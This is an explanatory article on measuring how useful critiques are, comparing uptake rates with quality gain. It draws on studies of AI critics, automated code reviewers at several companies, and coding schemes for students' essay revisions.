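# Uptake rate versus quality gain as measures of critique usefulness

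## What uptake and quality gain measure

A critique is a set of comments that point out faults in a piece of work or suggest changes to it. Teachers critique essays, programmers critique each other's code, referees critique manuscripts, and language models now do all of these. The critic is the person or system that writes the critique, and the reviser is the person or model that reads it and may then change the draft.

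Two common measures of a critic's usefulness are uptake rate and quality gain. The uptake rate is the share of comments, or of revisers, for which a record shows that someone acted on the critique. The quality gain is the quality of the work after revision with the critique minus the quality it would have had after revision without it. Most deployed systems report uptake because their logs already contain it. People want quality gain from a critic, but it is much harder to measure because nobody observes the revision the same author would have made without the critique.

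The choice between uptake and quality gain matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People increasingly have to judge work they cannot easily check alone, and models that write critiques might help them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people who saw up to eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. Critiques also raised the share of deliberately planted flaws that people found from 27% to 45%. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), model critics caught more inserted bugs in code than experienced human contractors did. Developers need a score to train such critics or choose between them. Using uptake as the score will favor critics whose comments people accept, but it is an open question whether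 those critics' comments also improve the work most.

### The ladder of uptake signs

"Uptake" covers signs of very different strength. Here they run from weakest to strongest.

| Sign | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comment viewed | The comment reached the reviser's screen | Whether the reviser read it |
| Thumbs up | The reviser liked the comment | Whether anything changed |
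| Thread closed | Somebody dealt with the comment, perhaps by dismissing it | Whether anything changed |
| Flagged passage changed | The text near the comment differs in a later version | Whether the comment prompted the change |
| Suggestion incorporated | A change matches what the comment asked for | Whether the change was complete, or right |
| Fault removed | The fault that the comment named is gone | Whether the fault mattered, and whether the repair broke something else |

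The weakest measures of uptake, such as a thumbs up or a stated intention to revise, mostly record attitudes. A writer's approval may not reflect an improvement in quality. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) found that writers who received an AI-written positive summary alongside their peer feedback thought it improved their revisions, but two independent raters found no significant difference in quality. Stated intentions may not lead to revisions either. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that many reviewers at a machine-learning conference intended to revise their reviews after receiving AI feedback, but followed through inconsistently.

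A "resolution rate" is the share of comments that somebody marked closed or whose flagged passage later changed. The "outdated rate" in some code-review systems measures only the later changes. *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (2026) traces one influential version to a 2015 study at Microsoft, which counted a comment as useful if the code changed within one to ten lines of it. This test is easy to automate, but it credits the comment with any nearby edit, even an unrelated one.

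Determining whether a writer implemented a comment requires comparing the comment with the revision. In *When peers agree, do students listen?*, Wu and Schunn (2020) had two writing experts do this for 107 secondary-school students who revised essays after peer feedback. A comment counted as implemented if some change could be read as an attempt to respond to it. The students implemented 61% of 1,582 comments on matters such as thesis, evidence and organisation. Inter-rater agreement was 0.74 by kappa, a statistic that measures how often independent raters give the same label, corrects for chance, and equals 1 when they always agree.

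A model can try to act on a critique without repairing the fault. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated attempts from repairs for language models working on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, where repairs can be checked against a reference answer. In the paper's "broadcast" arrangement, three models discuss a shared answer and must all approve it. When the first answer was wrong, the models repaired it in 25.7% of cases, tried and failed in 48.1%, and neglected the available critique in 26.2%. Uptake is therefore 73.8% if any attempt counts and 25.7% if only repairs count.

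An uptake rate is close to uninterpretable without its sign and its denominator, and the denominator matters about as much as the sign. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), a study of trainee teachers, divides the number of suggestions the trainees implemented by the number of errors the feedback provider recognised, so its rate is not a share of comments. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes a stricter criterion used by Amazon's code-checking tool. The tool applies many separate rules to a code change, and a rule counts as fixed only if none of its warnings remain when the developer merges the change. A developer who repairs four of the five warnings from one rule would score 80% per comment and zero by Amazon's count.

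### Quality gain and the missing revision

Write Q0 for the quality of the draft, Q1(c) for its quality after revision with critique c, and Q1(none) for its quality after a revision in which the reviser had the same chance to make changes but no critique. The before-and-after gain is

Q1(c) − Q0

and the quality gain is

E[Q1(c)] − E[Q1(none)]

where E is an average over drafts and revisers. The average is there because a person cannot revise the same draft twice from a fresh start, once with the critique and once without. Researchers instead compare groups. The group that may revise but gets no critique is the no-feedback control, and the cleanest designs assign people to groups at random and compare everyone as assigned, whether or not they read the feedback (an intention-to-treat comparison).

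The before-and-after gain equals the quality gain plus whatever revisers achieve by themselves, E[Q1(none)] − Q0. That last term can be large. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured it on a writing benchmark using a model, which, unlike a person, can start over from the same draft repeatedly. The model revised the same set of responses, which averaged 72.33 points, under several kinds of feedback. The score rose by 2.78 with critiques written for those responses by a specially trained critic, and by 0.97 with no critique. The quality gain was therefore 1.81, and about a third of the before-and-after gain would have occurred without a critique.

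They also shuffled the critiques, so that each response received comments meant for a different one. The score still rose by 0.55, but it ended up 0.42 points lower than with no critique. A before-and-after measure therefore makes these irrelevant critiques look mildly helpful.

A before-and-after comparison is enough to rank two critics that face the same drafts and the same revisers, because subtracting the same control from both does not change which one is ahead. The control is needed to find out whether either critic improves revisions more than having no critique, and sometimes neither does. In the summarization work of Saunders and colleagues, a model's revisions with a critique appeared to beat its revisions without one only when the model had first written several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful.

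### Uptake as one factor of the benefit

Suppose a critique contains n comments, the reviser adopts a share u of them, and each adopted comment changes the quality of the work by v on average. Then, roughly,

before-and-after gain ≈ n × u × v + side effects

The side effects are changes that no comment asked for. A remark about one paragraph may lead the reviser to notice the same fault in another, or a long list of comments may take up time the reviser would have spent on improvements of their own. The formula is only rough because the values of two comments about the same fault do not simply add. Since v is an average over *adopted* comments, it depends on the reviser's choices as well as the critic's. Uptake is u, and a high u is compatible with any value of v, including a negative one.

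In this example with invented numbers, Critic A makes ten comments. Revisers adopt 80% of them, and each adopted comment adds 0.1 points of quality. Critic B makes four comments. Revisers adopt 25% of them, and each adopted comment adds 2 points. The example ignores side effects at first and assumes that revisers with no critique improve their drafts by 0.6 points. The last two rows show what happens if one adopted comment is harmful and lowers quality by a point.

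| Case | Adopted | Uptake rate (adopted comments / all comments) | Before-and-after gain | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Critic B | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Critic A, one harmful | 8 of 10 | 80% | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Critic B, one harmful | 1 of 4 | 25% | −1.0 | −1.6 |

A scores far higher than B on uptake but far lower on quality gain. A single bad comment cancels the gain from A's seven good ones without changing its uptake rate. B's result depends entirely on one comment. If that comment is harmful with probability p, B's expected quality gain is 1.4 − 3p, so B stays ahead of A with no harmful comments as long as p is below 40%.

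Setting the side effects to zero assumes that revisers with a critique do only what the comments ask and give up the 0.6 points they would have gained alone. If they instead make all of those improvements as well, and none overlap with the comments, the quality gains in the first two rows become 0.8 and 2.0. The order stays the same, but A goes from barely worth reading to clearly useful. How far a critique displaces the reviser's own effort has to be measured, and an uptake log doesn't record it.

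### How the two measures come apart

Trivial comments are the easiest way to get a high uptake rate and little else. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automatic code reviewer and give a formula for the value of one comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment about a typo in a private notebook saves almost nothing and still takes time to check, so its value can be negative even if the author fixes the typo. Luo and colleagues found the same preference for easy fixes at Amazon. Developers usually fix a warning about a password left in the code, because removing it is easy, but they fix warnings about weak encryption much less often, because other programs may depend on the old method.

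Then there are changes that would have happened anyway. Revisers change things whether or not anyone comments, and a count of changes gives no hint of their worth. In *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021), students who got no feedback on their revisions made more changes of content, and had the lowest gain in essay score. (The score difference was significant only against the group with detailed sentence-level feedback.)

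Partial repairs are harder to classify, because a reviser may carry out only the easy half of an ambitious suggestion. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a small critic asked for a new rival and a stronger mentor in a martial-arts story, and the reviser largely complied. A larger critic asked for a redesign that tied together symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the reviser adopted only isolated pieces. A model judge rated the larger critic's comments as better but the reviser's adherence to them as much worse, at 3.50 out of 10 against 8.75 for the small critic's. Across 1,000 writing tasks with this reviser, moving to the larger critic lowered average adherence by 0.22 points and raised the average gain by 0.09. Both differences are small, but choosing between the critics by adherence would have favored the one with the smaller gain.

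Revisers also adopt wrong advice. The students in Wu and Schunn's study were only slightly more likely to implement good comments on their essays. Implementation correlated at 0.13 with a comment's quality, defined by whether following it would improve the essay, and at 0.23 with the number of comments on the same topic. Students implemented 143 low-quality comments on topics that came up more than once. Most of these (104) overlapped with a good comment on the same issue, so the students may have been following the good comment even though the bad one was also counted as implemented.

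Uptake rate can understate the usefulness of good advice that revisers ignore. During a company-wide clean-up in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 automatic warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Some of this neglect was sensible, because many of the bugs were real but too unimportant to fix. Ignored advice may also help later. A developer who cannot replace weak encryption today may choose a stronger method in the next project, but the log will still show the original comment as a failure.

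### The case for counting uptake

Uptake is still worth counting because it takes little effort to collect and can be measured continuously. By October 2025 the OpenAI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day, too many for any panel of expert judges to assess. Uptake also reflects the decisions of working programmers with their own code at stake. Inside OpenAI, they responded to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments with a code change. Luo and colleagues add that the usual academic measures are infeasible on industrial code because nobody has a full list of its true faults.

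Google's engineers call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even when the fault was real. Side effects and later learning aside, a critique that nobody acts on cannot improve the work, so in the formula u = 0 makes the product zero however large v might have been. In their mathematics experiment, Yang and colleagues compared the broadcast arrangement with a pipeline in which a dedicated reviewer sends advice to a solver. The pipeline's reviewer was more often right when it raised an alarm (86% against 64%), but its useful critiques changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, against 93.5% under broadcast, and the pipeline solved fewer problems (85.2% against 89.2%). Broadcast also responded more to bad critiques, revising 29% of correct answers after a false alarm, against 8% for the pipeline. The two arrangements differ in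 other ways too, so uptake may not explain the whole gap in problems solved.

Low uptake is therefore better evidence than high uptake. A rate near zero limits how much the critique can have improved the current draft, but the draft can get worse even when the rate is near 100%.

Uptake can also help assign credit when outcomes are available. A draft may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which trains models on critiques from a weaker model, keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique was relevant and useful. Kim and colleagues tested a related idea by training a critic only on whether the revision beat the draft, which produced a before-and-after gain of 2.11 points. The critic behind the 2.78 figure was also rewarded when its comments were valid and when the reviser followed them. The experiment does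 not separate the effect of checking validity from that of checking uptake, and both the reviser and the judge were models.

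## Coding schemes for revisions

A log can show that a passage changed after a comment, but someone has to compare the two drafts and classify the differences to find out whether the change answered the comment and whether it helped. Education researchers have done this for decades, mostly with essays, and their coding schemes determine what their uptake rates measure.

### From two drafts to a verdict

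To code revisions, a researcher aligns the two drafts, divides the differences into units, labels each unit, links it to a comment, and judges whether the change improved the text. In *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing*, Afrin, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied most of these steps to essays by 143 American fifth- and sixth-graders (aged about 10 to 12).

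The drafts were aligned by hand, sentence by sentence. An added sentence has no match in the first draft, and a deleted one has no match in the second. A sentence that a pupil moves counts as both a deletion and an addition, so a pupil who only reorders a paragraph can appear to have rewritten it. Thorough rewriting causes a similar problem, because nobody can say which old sentence a new one came from.

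The choice of unit affects every later count. Afrin and colleagues used whole sentences and found 1,475 revisions. If a pupil fixes a comma and adds a fact in the same sentence, the coder counts one revision and has to pick a single label for both changes. Smaller units would separate the changes but give coders more boundaries to disagree about.

Raters agreed fairly well on the purpose of each revision (kappa = 0.75). The pupils received feedback only on evidence and reasoning, but 700 of their 1,475 revisions dealt with something else, such as wording or grammar.

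Linking an edit to a comment is the weakest step, because the drafts don't record why the pupil made the change. A coder can see that the feedback asked for evidence and that the second draft has more of it, but the pupil might have added it anyway. Afrin and colleagues looked only at revisions on the topics of the feedback, arguing that other improvements are easier to attribute to the chance to reread the essay. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't exclude on-topic revisions that the pupil would have made without the feedback.

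Coders can also miss real links if they check only the flagged passage, because a comment may prompt a repair elsewhere. When several comments ask for the same thing, a single edit counts as uptake of all of them, as probably happened in Wu and Schunn's study. Researchers could estimate the number of false links by shuffling the comments, as Kim and colleagues did when scoring revisions, and coding each comment against the work of somebody who never saw it. If coders find "uptake" in 30% of those pairs, a rate of 60% among the real recipients is much less impressive.

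Coders can judge the quality of each edit or of the whole essay. Judging each edit shows which comments led to useful changes, but it can miss their combined effect, since five good additions may still make an essay longer and less coherent. A judgement of the whole essay includes that effect but can't be traced back to particular comments.

### Three schemes

The best-known taxonomy, from Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's *Analyzing Revision* (1981), separates revisions by whether they change the text's meaning. Surface changes include formal corrections (spelling, tense, punctuation) and changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Meaning changes add or remove information. They are "macrostructure" changes if they would alter a summary of the text, and "microstructure" changes otherwise. A coder can apply the taxonomy without knowing what the critique said, so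 it can't measure uptake by itself. It doesn't measure quality either, since replacing a true claim with a false one counts as a meaning change, just as correcting a false claim does.

ArgRewrite, a revision tool from the University of Pittsburgh, keeps the division between surface and content but also labels the purpose of each change. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* lists three surface purposes (grammar and conventions, fluency, organisation) and six content purposes (claim, reasoning, evidence, rebuttal, precision, and other content). These labels are much more useful for linking edits to comments, because researchers can compare a request for evidence with the number of evidence revisions. But the "evidence" label covers irrelevant facts as well as decisive ones.

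The third scheme belongs to eRevise, a system that scores how well a pupil uses evidence from an article and then selects prewritten advice, such as "Use more evidence from the article". Its researchers gave each pair of drafts a score from 0 to 3 for improvement in line with the advice that the pupil received:

- 0: no attempt to implement the feedback
- 1: an attempt, but no improvement in evidence or reasoning
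- 2: slight improvement
- 3: substantive improvement

Two researchers scored 35 of the 143 pairs independently and reached a kappa of 0.77.

Afrin and colleagues then added codes for single sentences. An evidence revision can be relevant, irrelevant, repeated, from outside the article, or minimal. A reasoning revision may link the evidence to the claim, fail to link it, paraphrase the evidence, repeat a generic explanation, offer personal commentary, or be minimal. In a second draft, one pupil added a sentence about malaria making adults ill and killing children. The pupil had already made this point earlier in the draft, so the coders marked the new sentence as a repetition. Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.83 for the evidence codes and 0.72 for the reasoning codes.

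The number of evidence revisions a pupil made did not correlate significantly with the improvement score (0.15). The correlation was 0.25 for added relevant evidence, 0.45 for added reasoning that linked evidence to the claim, and 0.01 for added repetitions. Some of this agreement comes from the design of the sentence codes, which the same team developed from its earlier work on the improvement score. Still, a scheme that recorded only whether a pupil revised the evidence would have missed most of what distinguished the improved essays.

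### One comment, three revisions

Here is an invented example. Pupils have read an article about school hours, and one of them writes:

> School should start later. The article says most teenagers sleep less than seven hours. This is bad for them.

The comment is "Use more evidence from the article." Consider three possible revisions:

- **A** adds "Many teenagers do not even get seven hours of sleep."
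- **B** adds two new facts from the article: "When one district moved its first lesson to nine, absences fell by a fifth. Teenage drivers had fewer crashes too."
- **C** replaces the last sentence with "Tired pupils forget what they learn, so a later start would help them do better."

The scores in the last column follow the definitions above and the more detailed rubric in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Young Students' Writing Revisions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

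| Revision | Faigley and Witte | ArgRewrite | eRevise sentence code | eRevise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Surface change (no new information) | Content: evidence | Repetition | 1 or 2 |
| B | Meaning change | Content: evidence, twice | Relevant evidence, twice | 3 |
| C | Meaning change | Content: reasoning | Links evidence to claim | 1 |

Revision A counts as uptake if the only requirement is that an evidence revision follows a request for evidence. Under the eRevise sentence code it is a failure, and under Faigley and Witte's taxonomy it isn't even a change of meaning. Its improvement score is ambiguous because the original scale gives a 1 for no improvement, but Li and colleagues say in one passage that repeating old evidence earns a 2.

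Revision C probably improves the paragraph more than A does, and it is the type of edit that correlated most strongly with improvement in the real essays. It still scores only 1 because the pupil supplied an explanation instead of the requested evidence. If the comment led the pupil to reread the paragraph and notice the gap, C's effect should still count toward the quality gain. An automatic check for changes near the comment would credit all three revisions equally.

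### Most pupils tried and few succeeded

*eRevis(ing)* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2020) reports on 143 pupils from seven teachers' classes. Each pupil wrote an essay on an article about fighting poverty in Kenya, received eRevise's feedback messages, and revised. Most made changes in line with the feedback, but few of these changes substantively improved the essay. Twenty percent of the pupils did not try to implement the feedback and generally just adjusted wording or mechanics.

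When the system prompted pupils for more evidence, those whose essays improved little or not at all often repeated evidence they had already used or brought in material from outside the article. When it prompted them to explain how their evidence supported the claim, many paraphrased the evidence, added a short conclusion, or wrote in general terms that evidence supports claims. These pupils had read the comments and acted on them, but they didn't know how to make the requested changes.

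Li and colleagues cite this study as finding that only 18% of pupils successfully implemented the feedback. The study's abstract reports that 20% made no attempt, but says only that "few" succeeded. Eighteen percent would be about 26 pupils, which is consistent with "few", but the figure is second-hand and should be cited as such.

The sentence codes give another uptake rate for the same essays. Afrin and colleagues found that only 10 pupils (7%) made no revision to evidence or reasoning. Since about 29 pupils scored 0 for "no attempt", at least about 19 must have revised their evidence or reasoning in ways the researchers did not count as an attempt. The share of pupils who took up the feedback is therefore 93% if any edit to evidence or reasoning counts, 80% if a researcher has to see an attempt, and perhaps 18% if the attempt has to succeed.

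The average score for use of evidence rose from 2.62 to 2.72 on a four-point scale, which was not statistically significant, according to Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*. The number of pieces of evidence and their specificity did rise significantly, but eRevise used those same two features to choose its messages, and its own software measured them. The 28 pupils who began with the top score could not score higher, and only 16 of them kept it, as *eRevise* (2019) reports. The other 12 either made their essays worse or were rated more strictly the second time.

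Even the rise of 0.10 is a before-and-after gain, because no class revised without eRevise.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. They had human raters score 600 pairs of drafts from the classes of 34 Louisiana teachers, this time about an article on space exploration.

Clear improvements, which scored 3, made up 11% of the pairs. Adding the pairs that scored 2, which the detailed rubric describes as in line with the feedback but little improved, raises the share to 45%. Counting every attempt raises it to 80%.

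How many people revise at all depends heavily on the setting. The 143 eRevise pupils were working in class on a task that required a second draft, and only 4 of them handed one in with no revisions. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake*, a 2026 opinion article, cites an analysis of FelloFish, a German platform that gives AI feedback on school writing. In that analysis, 48% of 14,236 learners changed nothing before resubmitting their text.

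### Liking the tool and writing a better essay

The ArgRewrite experiment compared students' opinions of a revision tool with experts' opinions of their essays. The tool shows writers what kinds of changes they made in their last revision so that they can plan the next one, but it doesn't point out faults. Eighty-six university students wrote an essay at home, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the tool for a second revision in the lab. A person corrected the software's labels behind the scenes so that labelling errors would not distort the comparison.

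Two experienced instructors scored every draft on a scale from 10 to 40. The gains below are differences between the average scores.

| Condition | What the tool showed about earlier revisions | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Gain before using the tool (draft 1 to 2) | Gain with the tool (draft 2 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 3.53 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| B | Surface or content | 3.77 | 1.49 | 0.86 |
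| C | Detailed purpose of each sentence revision | 4.33 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| D | Detailed purpose of changes within sentences | 4.11 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

Students found C and D significantly more useful than A. Their gains with the tool did not differ significantly between any conditions, and the group that saw no revision feedback gained slightly more than groups B and D.

The only significant difference in essay gains is between groups C and A, measured from the first draft to the third. Group C gained 1.52 points more than group A, but 1.23 of those points had appeared by the second draft, before students were randomly assigned to groups or had used the tool. The tool therefore can't have caused that early lead. This also weakens the earlier observation that students without revision feedback made more content changes and gained least.

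The experiment had about 20 students per group, and agreement between the two scorers was only 0.54 (weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more). It could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that the tool is useless. However, the results do show that a clear difference in perceived usefulness is poor evidence of a difference in quality.

### Uptake and text quality with Pigai

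In *From process to product*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2023) followed 42 first-year English majors at a Chinese university who used Pigai, an automatic essay-marking system, for a semester. Pigai flags errors and offers optional suggestions, mostly synonyms. They coded the students' responses to this feedback on three of their five essays, and counted both correct and incorrect revisions as uptake. Two coders agreed on 85% of the uptake codes they both assigned.

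Across the three essays, the weaker and stronger students both acted on 70% of the error flags, but the weaker students took up only 12% of the optional suggestions, compared with 22% for the stronger ones. Because Pigai made several times as many suggestions as error flags, the uptake rate for all comments was only 26% for the weaker group and 31% for the stronger one. These combined rates greatly understate how often students acted on error flags.

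Ignoring a comment was sometimes the right decision. One of the stronger students rejected a warning about a sentence fragment because the sentence was complete. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of Pigai by Bai and Hu, in which 98% of the comments on mechanics were correct, 58% of those on grammar, and 22% of those on word combinations. Students took up 74%, 51% and 12% of the comments in these categories. Uptake closely followed accuracy in that study, perhaps because students could tell which comments to trust, though mechanical errors are also the easiest to fix.

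Writing accuracy improved over the semester, with the share of error-free clauses rising from 39% to 51% among the weaker students and from 50% to 54% among the stronger ones. The researchers measured the 70% uptake in revised essays, but they measured accuracy in a test before the course, the first draft of the third essay, and a test afterwards. The accuracy figures therefore reflect what students learned and don't show how much each revision improved the essay. The study also had no group without Pigai, and all the students were taking a weekly writing class.

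### Letting a model do the coding

Hand coding is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two drafts, the feedback and the rubric, and asked for the 0–3 score. GPT-4's score matched the human score exactly in 52% of the 600 pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.60. Human raters had matched each other in 82% to 83% of the pairs they both scored, with a kappa of about 0.75. Adding a worked example with the raters' reasons raised exact agreement only to 54.5%. Having the model follow the raters' procedure step by step lowered it to 36%.

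With the worked example, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters most often when the feedback had asked for more evidence (66% exact agreement) and less often when it had asked for detail or explanation (50% to 53%). It also gave the top score less often than they did. Li and colleagues suggest that the raters allowed for the pupils' age and gave credit for effort. If so, some of the disagreement is about what the score should mean, and a newer model that matched the raters perfectly would also reproduce their leniency.

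A later version of the system codes revisions automatically while pupils are still working. *eRevise+RF* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2025) describes its deployment with 406 pupils, who wrote up to three drafts and received advice on both their essays and their revisions. The researchers checked its classifiers against human labels using F1, a measure of accuracy that is lowered by missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none.

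| Question about a revision | Classifier | F1 | Revisions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface or content? | Small language model | 0.96 | 1,525 |
| Evidence or reasoning? | ChatGPT | 0.66 | 1,046 |
| Successful or unsuccessful? | Small language model, with context extracted by ChatGPT | 0.70 | 1,024 |

The software is nearly perfect at Faigley and Witte's basic distinction between surface changes and meaning changes, but much less reliable at deciding whether a revision worked. Results may be worse in live use than the table suggests, because the tests in the last two rows used human labels to filter out surface changes first, while a working system has to rely on its own earlier classifications.

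The success classifier erred mostly by labeling revisions successful when humans had judged them unsuccessful. These errors inflate the measured success rate, especially for a critic whose comments prompt many failed attempts. A comparison could therefore understate the difference between two critics, or even rank them in the wrong order if the classifier mislabels one critic's failures more often than the other's.

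Other errors do less damage because they are about the same size in both drafts and cancel when a researcher subtracts one count from the other. The same system overcounted the pieces of evidence in first drafts, finding an average of 2.56 where humans found 2.20. But it overcounted in second drafts by about as much, so its estimate of the increase (0.63) was close to the human one (0.59). A count of successful revisions involves no such subtraction, and neither does the model-based count of incorporated suggestions in the ICLR 2025 reviewing experiment. Both need a hand-coded sample for each critic to show how often the model counts a change that didn't do what the comment asked.

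## Acceptance and resolution counts in deployed code review

In code review, other programmers read and comment on a proposed change to a program before it joins the main code. The author then edits the code or explains why not, and the platform stores every comment and version.

Published uptake rates for AI reviewers range from about 1% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts.

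### Five ways to count

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs an AI reviewer called BitsAI-CR that has more than 12,000 weekly users. One language model proposes comments based on 219 review rules, and a second discards those that look wrong. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BITSAI-CR*, measure it with an outdated rate:

outdated rate = comments seen whose flagged lines later changed / all comments seen

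The rate covers comments that authors saw within a one-week window, and a comment counts toward it if any flagged line changes. For Go, one of ByteDance's main programming languages, the rate peaked at 26.7% in week 18 of tracking. The company's human reviewers score between 35% and 46% on the same measure.

The system's precision, the share of its comments that annotators judged correct, peaked at 75%. That number isn't specific to Go, but if it and the figure for Go applied to the same comments, at least 48% of all comments would be correct but not followed by a change to the flagged lines.

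Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's written style guidance. In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) compared 6,000 pairs of code versions, each with the version that drew a comment and the version the developer finally merged. In 50% of the pairs, the model no longer made the comment on the same lines of the merged version. An unrelated edit can also make a comment disappear, so they inspected 40 of these pairs by hand and found that the developer had directly fixed the issue in 80%. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives their estimate that developers resolve about 40% of comments.

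With only forty pairs, the margin of error alone puts the resolution rate anywhere from about 33% to 45%. Still, any company could make this correction with little effort, and the corrected rate comes much closer to measuring how often authors fixed the fault than a count of comments that disappeared.

At Beko, a home-appliance maker, company policy requires developers to label every comment on their code before they merge it. "Resolved" means they implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" means it was faulty or impossible to implement, and "Closed" means they did not implement it for some other reason. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers labeled 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as resolved, with 55% in one project and 90% in another.

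I would not take those labels at face value.

Developers can click "Resolved" as easily as any other label, and the policy rewards them for clearing comments. The study counted roughly 1,040 comments labeled resolved, but only 88 commits (saved sets of edits) between the tool's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after human comments. One commit can address many comments, but Cihan and colleagues warn that developers may have chosen "Resolved" where another label was right.

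*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI reviewers that GitHub projects can add to their workflow. One language model judged whether a comment contained a specific suggestion, and another checked the later edits to see whether the code author had fully carried out at least one. In the same 51 projects over the same periods, code authors addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from four AI tools.

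These are shares of all comments, including praise, summaries and advice too vague to follow. Among comments with a specific suggestion, the rates are about 75% for humans and 1% to 25% for the tools.

In the same data, uptake would look higher if a comment counted as taken up whenever the file later changed. For the two tools that comment on particular blocks of code, the file changed after 48% of comments, but authors addressed only about 17%. For human comments, the figures are 92% and 60%. Counting file changes would therefore have made uptake look almost three times as high as it was for the tools, and about one and a half times as high for human reviewers.

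The most recent of these studies, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), uses the weakest sign of resolution. It counts a comment as resolved if somebody marked its discussion thread as resolved. The study covers 54,713 comments by three AI agents on 341 Python projects, and the resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but the thread was still open. In 114 of them (24%), the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. Counting only resolved threads therefore misses some uptake, although the 93% of unresolved comments that had no reply may differ. They did not check how many resolved threads people had closed without fixing anything.

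Both GitHub studies examine AI comments on public projects, but the best tool in one scores 19.2% and the best tool in the other scores 72.9%. The later agents are probably better critics, but the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much better they are.

The table applies each count to four things an author might do. It assumes that the author labels comments honestly and closes the thread every time, and that the models involved make no mistakes.

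| What the author does | ByteDance | Google, before the hand check | Beko | GitHub tools | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformats the flagged lines and leaves the fault | Counts | – | – | – | Counts |
| Repairs the fault by adding lines outside the flagged range | – | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Deletes the file for an unrelated reason | Counts | Counts | – | – | Counts |
| Rejects the comment and changes nothing | – | – | – | – | Counts |

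### Spelling errors and SQL injection

Uptake would be a reasonable stand-in for value if developers acted mainly on the comments that mattered most. ByteDance's figures allow a rough test of this, because Sun, Xu and colleagues give an outdated rate for each of 41 comment categories. The rates for eleven of those categories are below.

| Category | Share of comments | Outdated rate |
|---|---|---|
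| Data format, conversion and comparison errors | 1.30% | 41.4% |
| Loop logic errors | 0.39% | 33.6% |
| Spelling errors | 7.97% | 31.5% |
| Cross-site scripting (a security hole in web pages) | 0.07% | 30.4% |
| Null pointers (using a value that is missing) | 22.79% | 27.6% |
| Magic numbers (unexplained constants) | 20.62% | 18.9% |
| Algorithm or business logic errors | 3.50% | 18.9% |
| Incorrect concurrency control | 0.65% | 17.9% |
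| Formatting errors | 0.60% | 13.5% |
| SQL injection | 0.08% | 11.5% |
| Variable naming conventions | 0.61% | 5.9% |

Developers changed the flagged code after 31.5% of comments about spelling and 11.5% of warnings about SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input field. They also changed code less often after comments about null pointers, which can crash a program, than after comments about spelling.

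The SQL injection rate is very uncertain, though, because it seems to come from only about 26 comments. The reported 11.54% matches 3 out of 26, and the other small categories imply a total of around 30,000 comments, of which 0.08% is about 26. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%. Cross-site scripting, which is just as serious, has a rate of 30.4%, but that probably comes from 7 out of 23 comments.

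The larger categories are more informative. In these, developers acted fairly often on comments about faulty loops and conversions but mostly ignored those about naming conventions, formatting and magic numbers, so the results don't support the view that developers fix trivia and ignore what matters. Weighting each category by its share of comments gives an outdated rate of about 27% for code defects and 21% for maintainability and readability.

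Algorithm errors (roughly 1,000 comments) and concurrency faults (roughly 200) are serious, but they have lower rates than spelling. The AI reviewer may be wrong about them more often, since they are hard to judge from a fragment of code. They are also harder to fix. The table can't separate these explanations because it doesn't give precision by category.

The order is reversed for the agents' comments on GitHub. Pooling the counts from Cynthia and colleagues gives a rate of 67% for comments about faulty behavior and 74% for comments about documentation, naming, structure and the like. Some of the difference may come from the mix of agents, since Cursor and Codex concentrate on faulty behavior and have lower rates overall.

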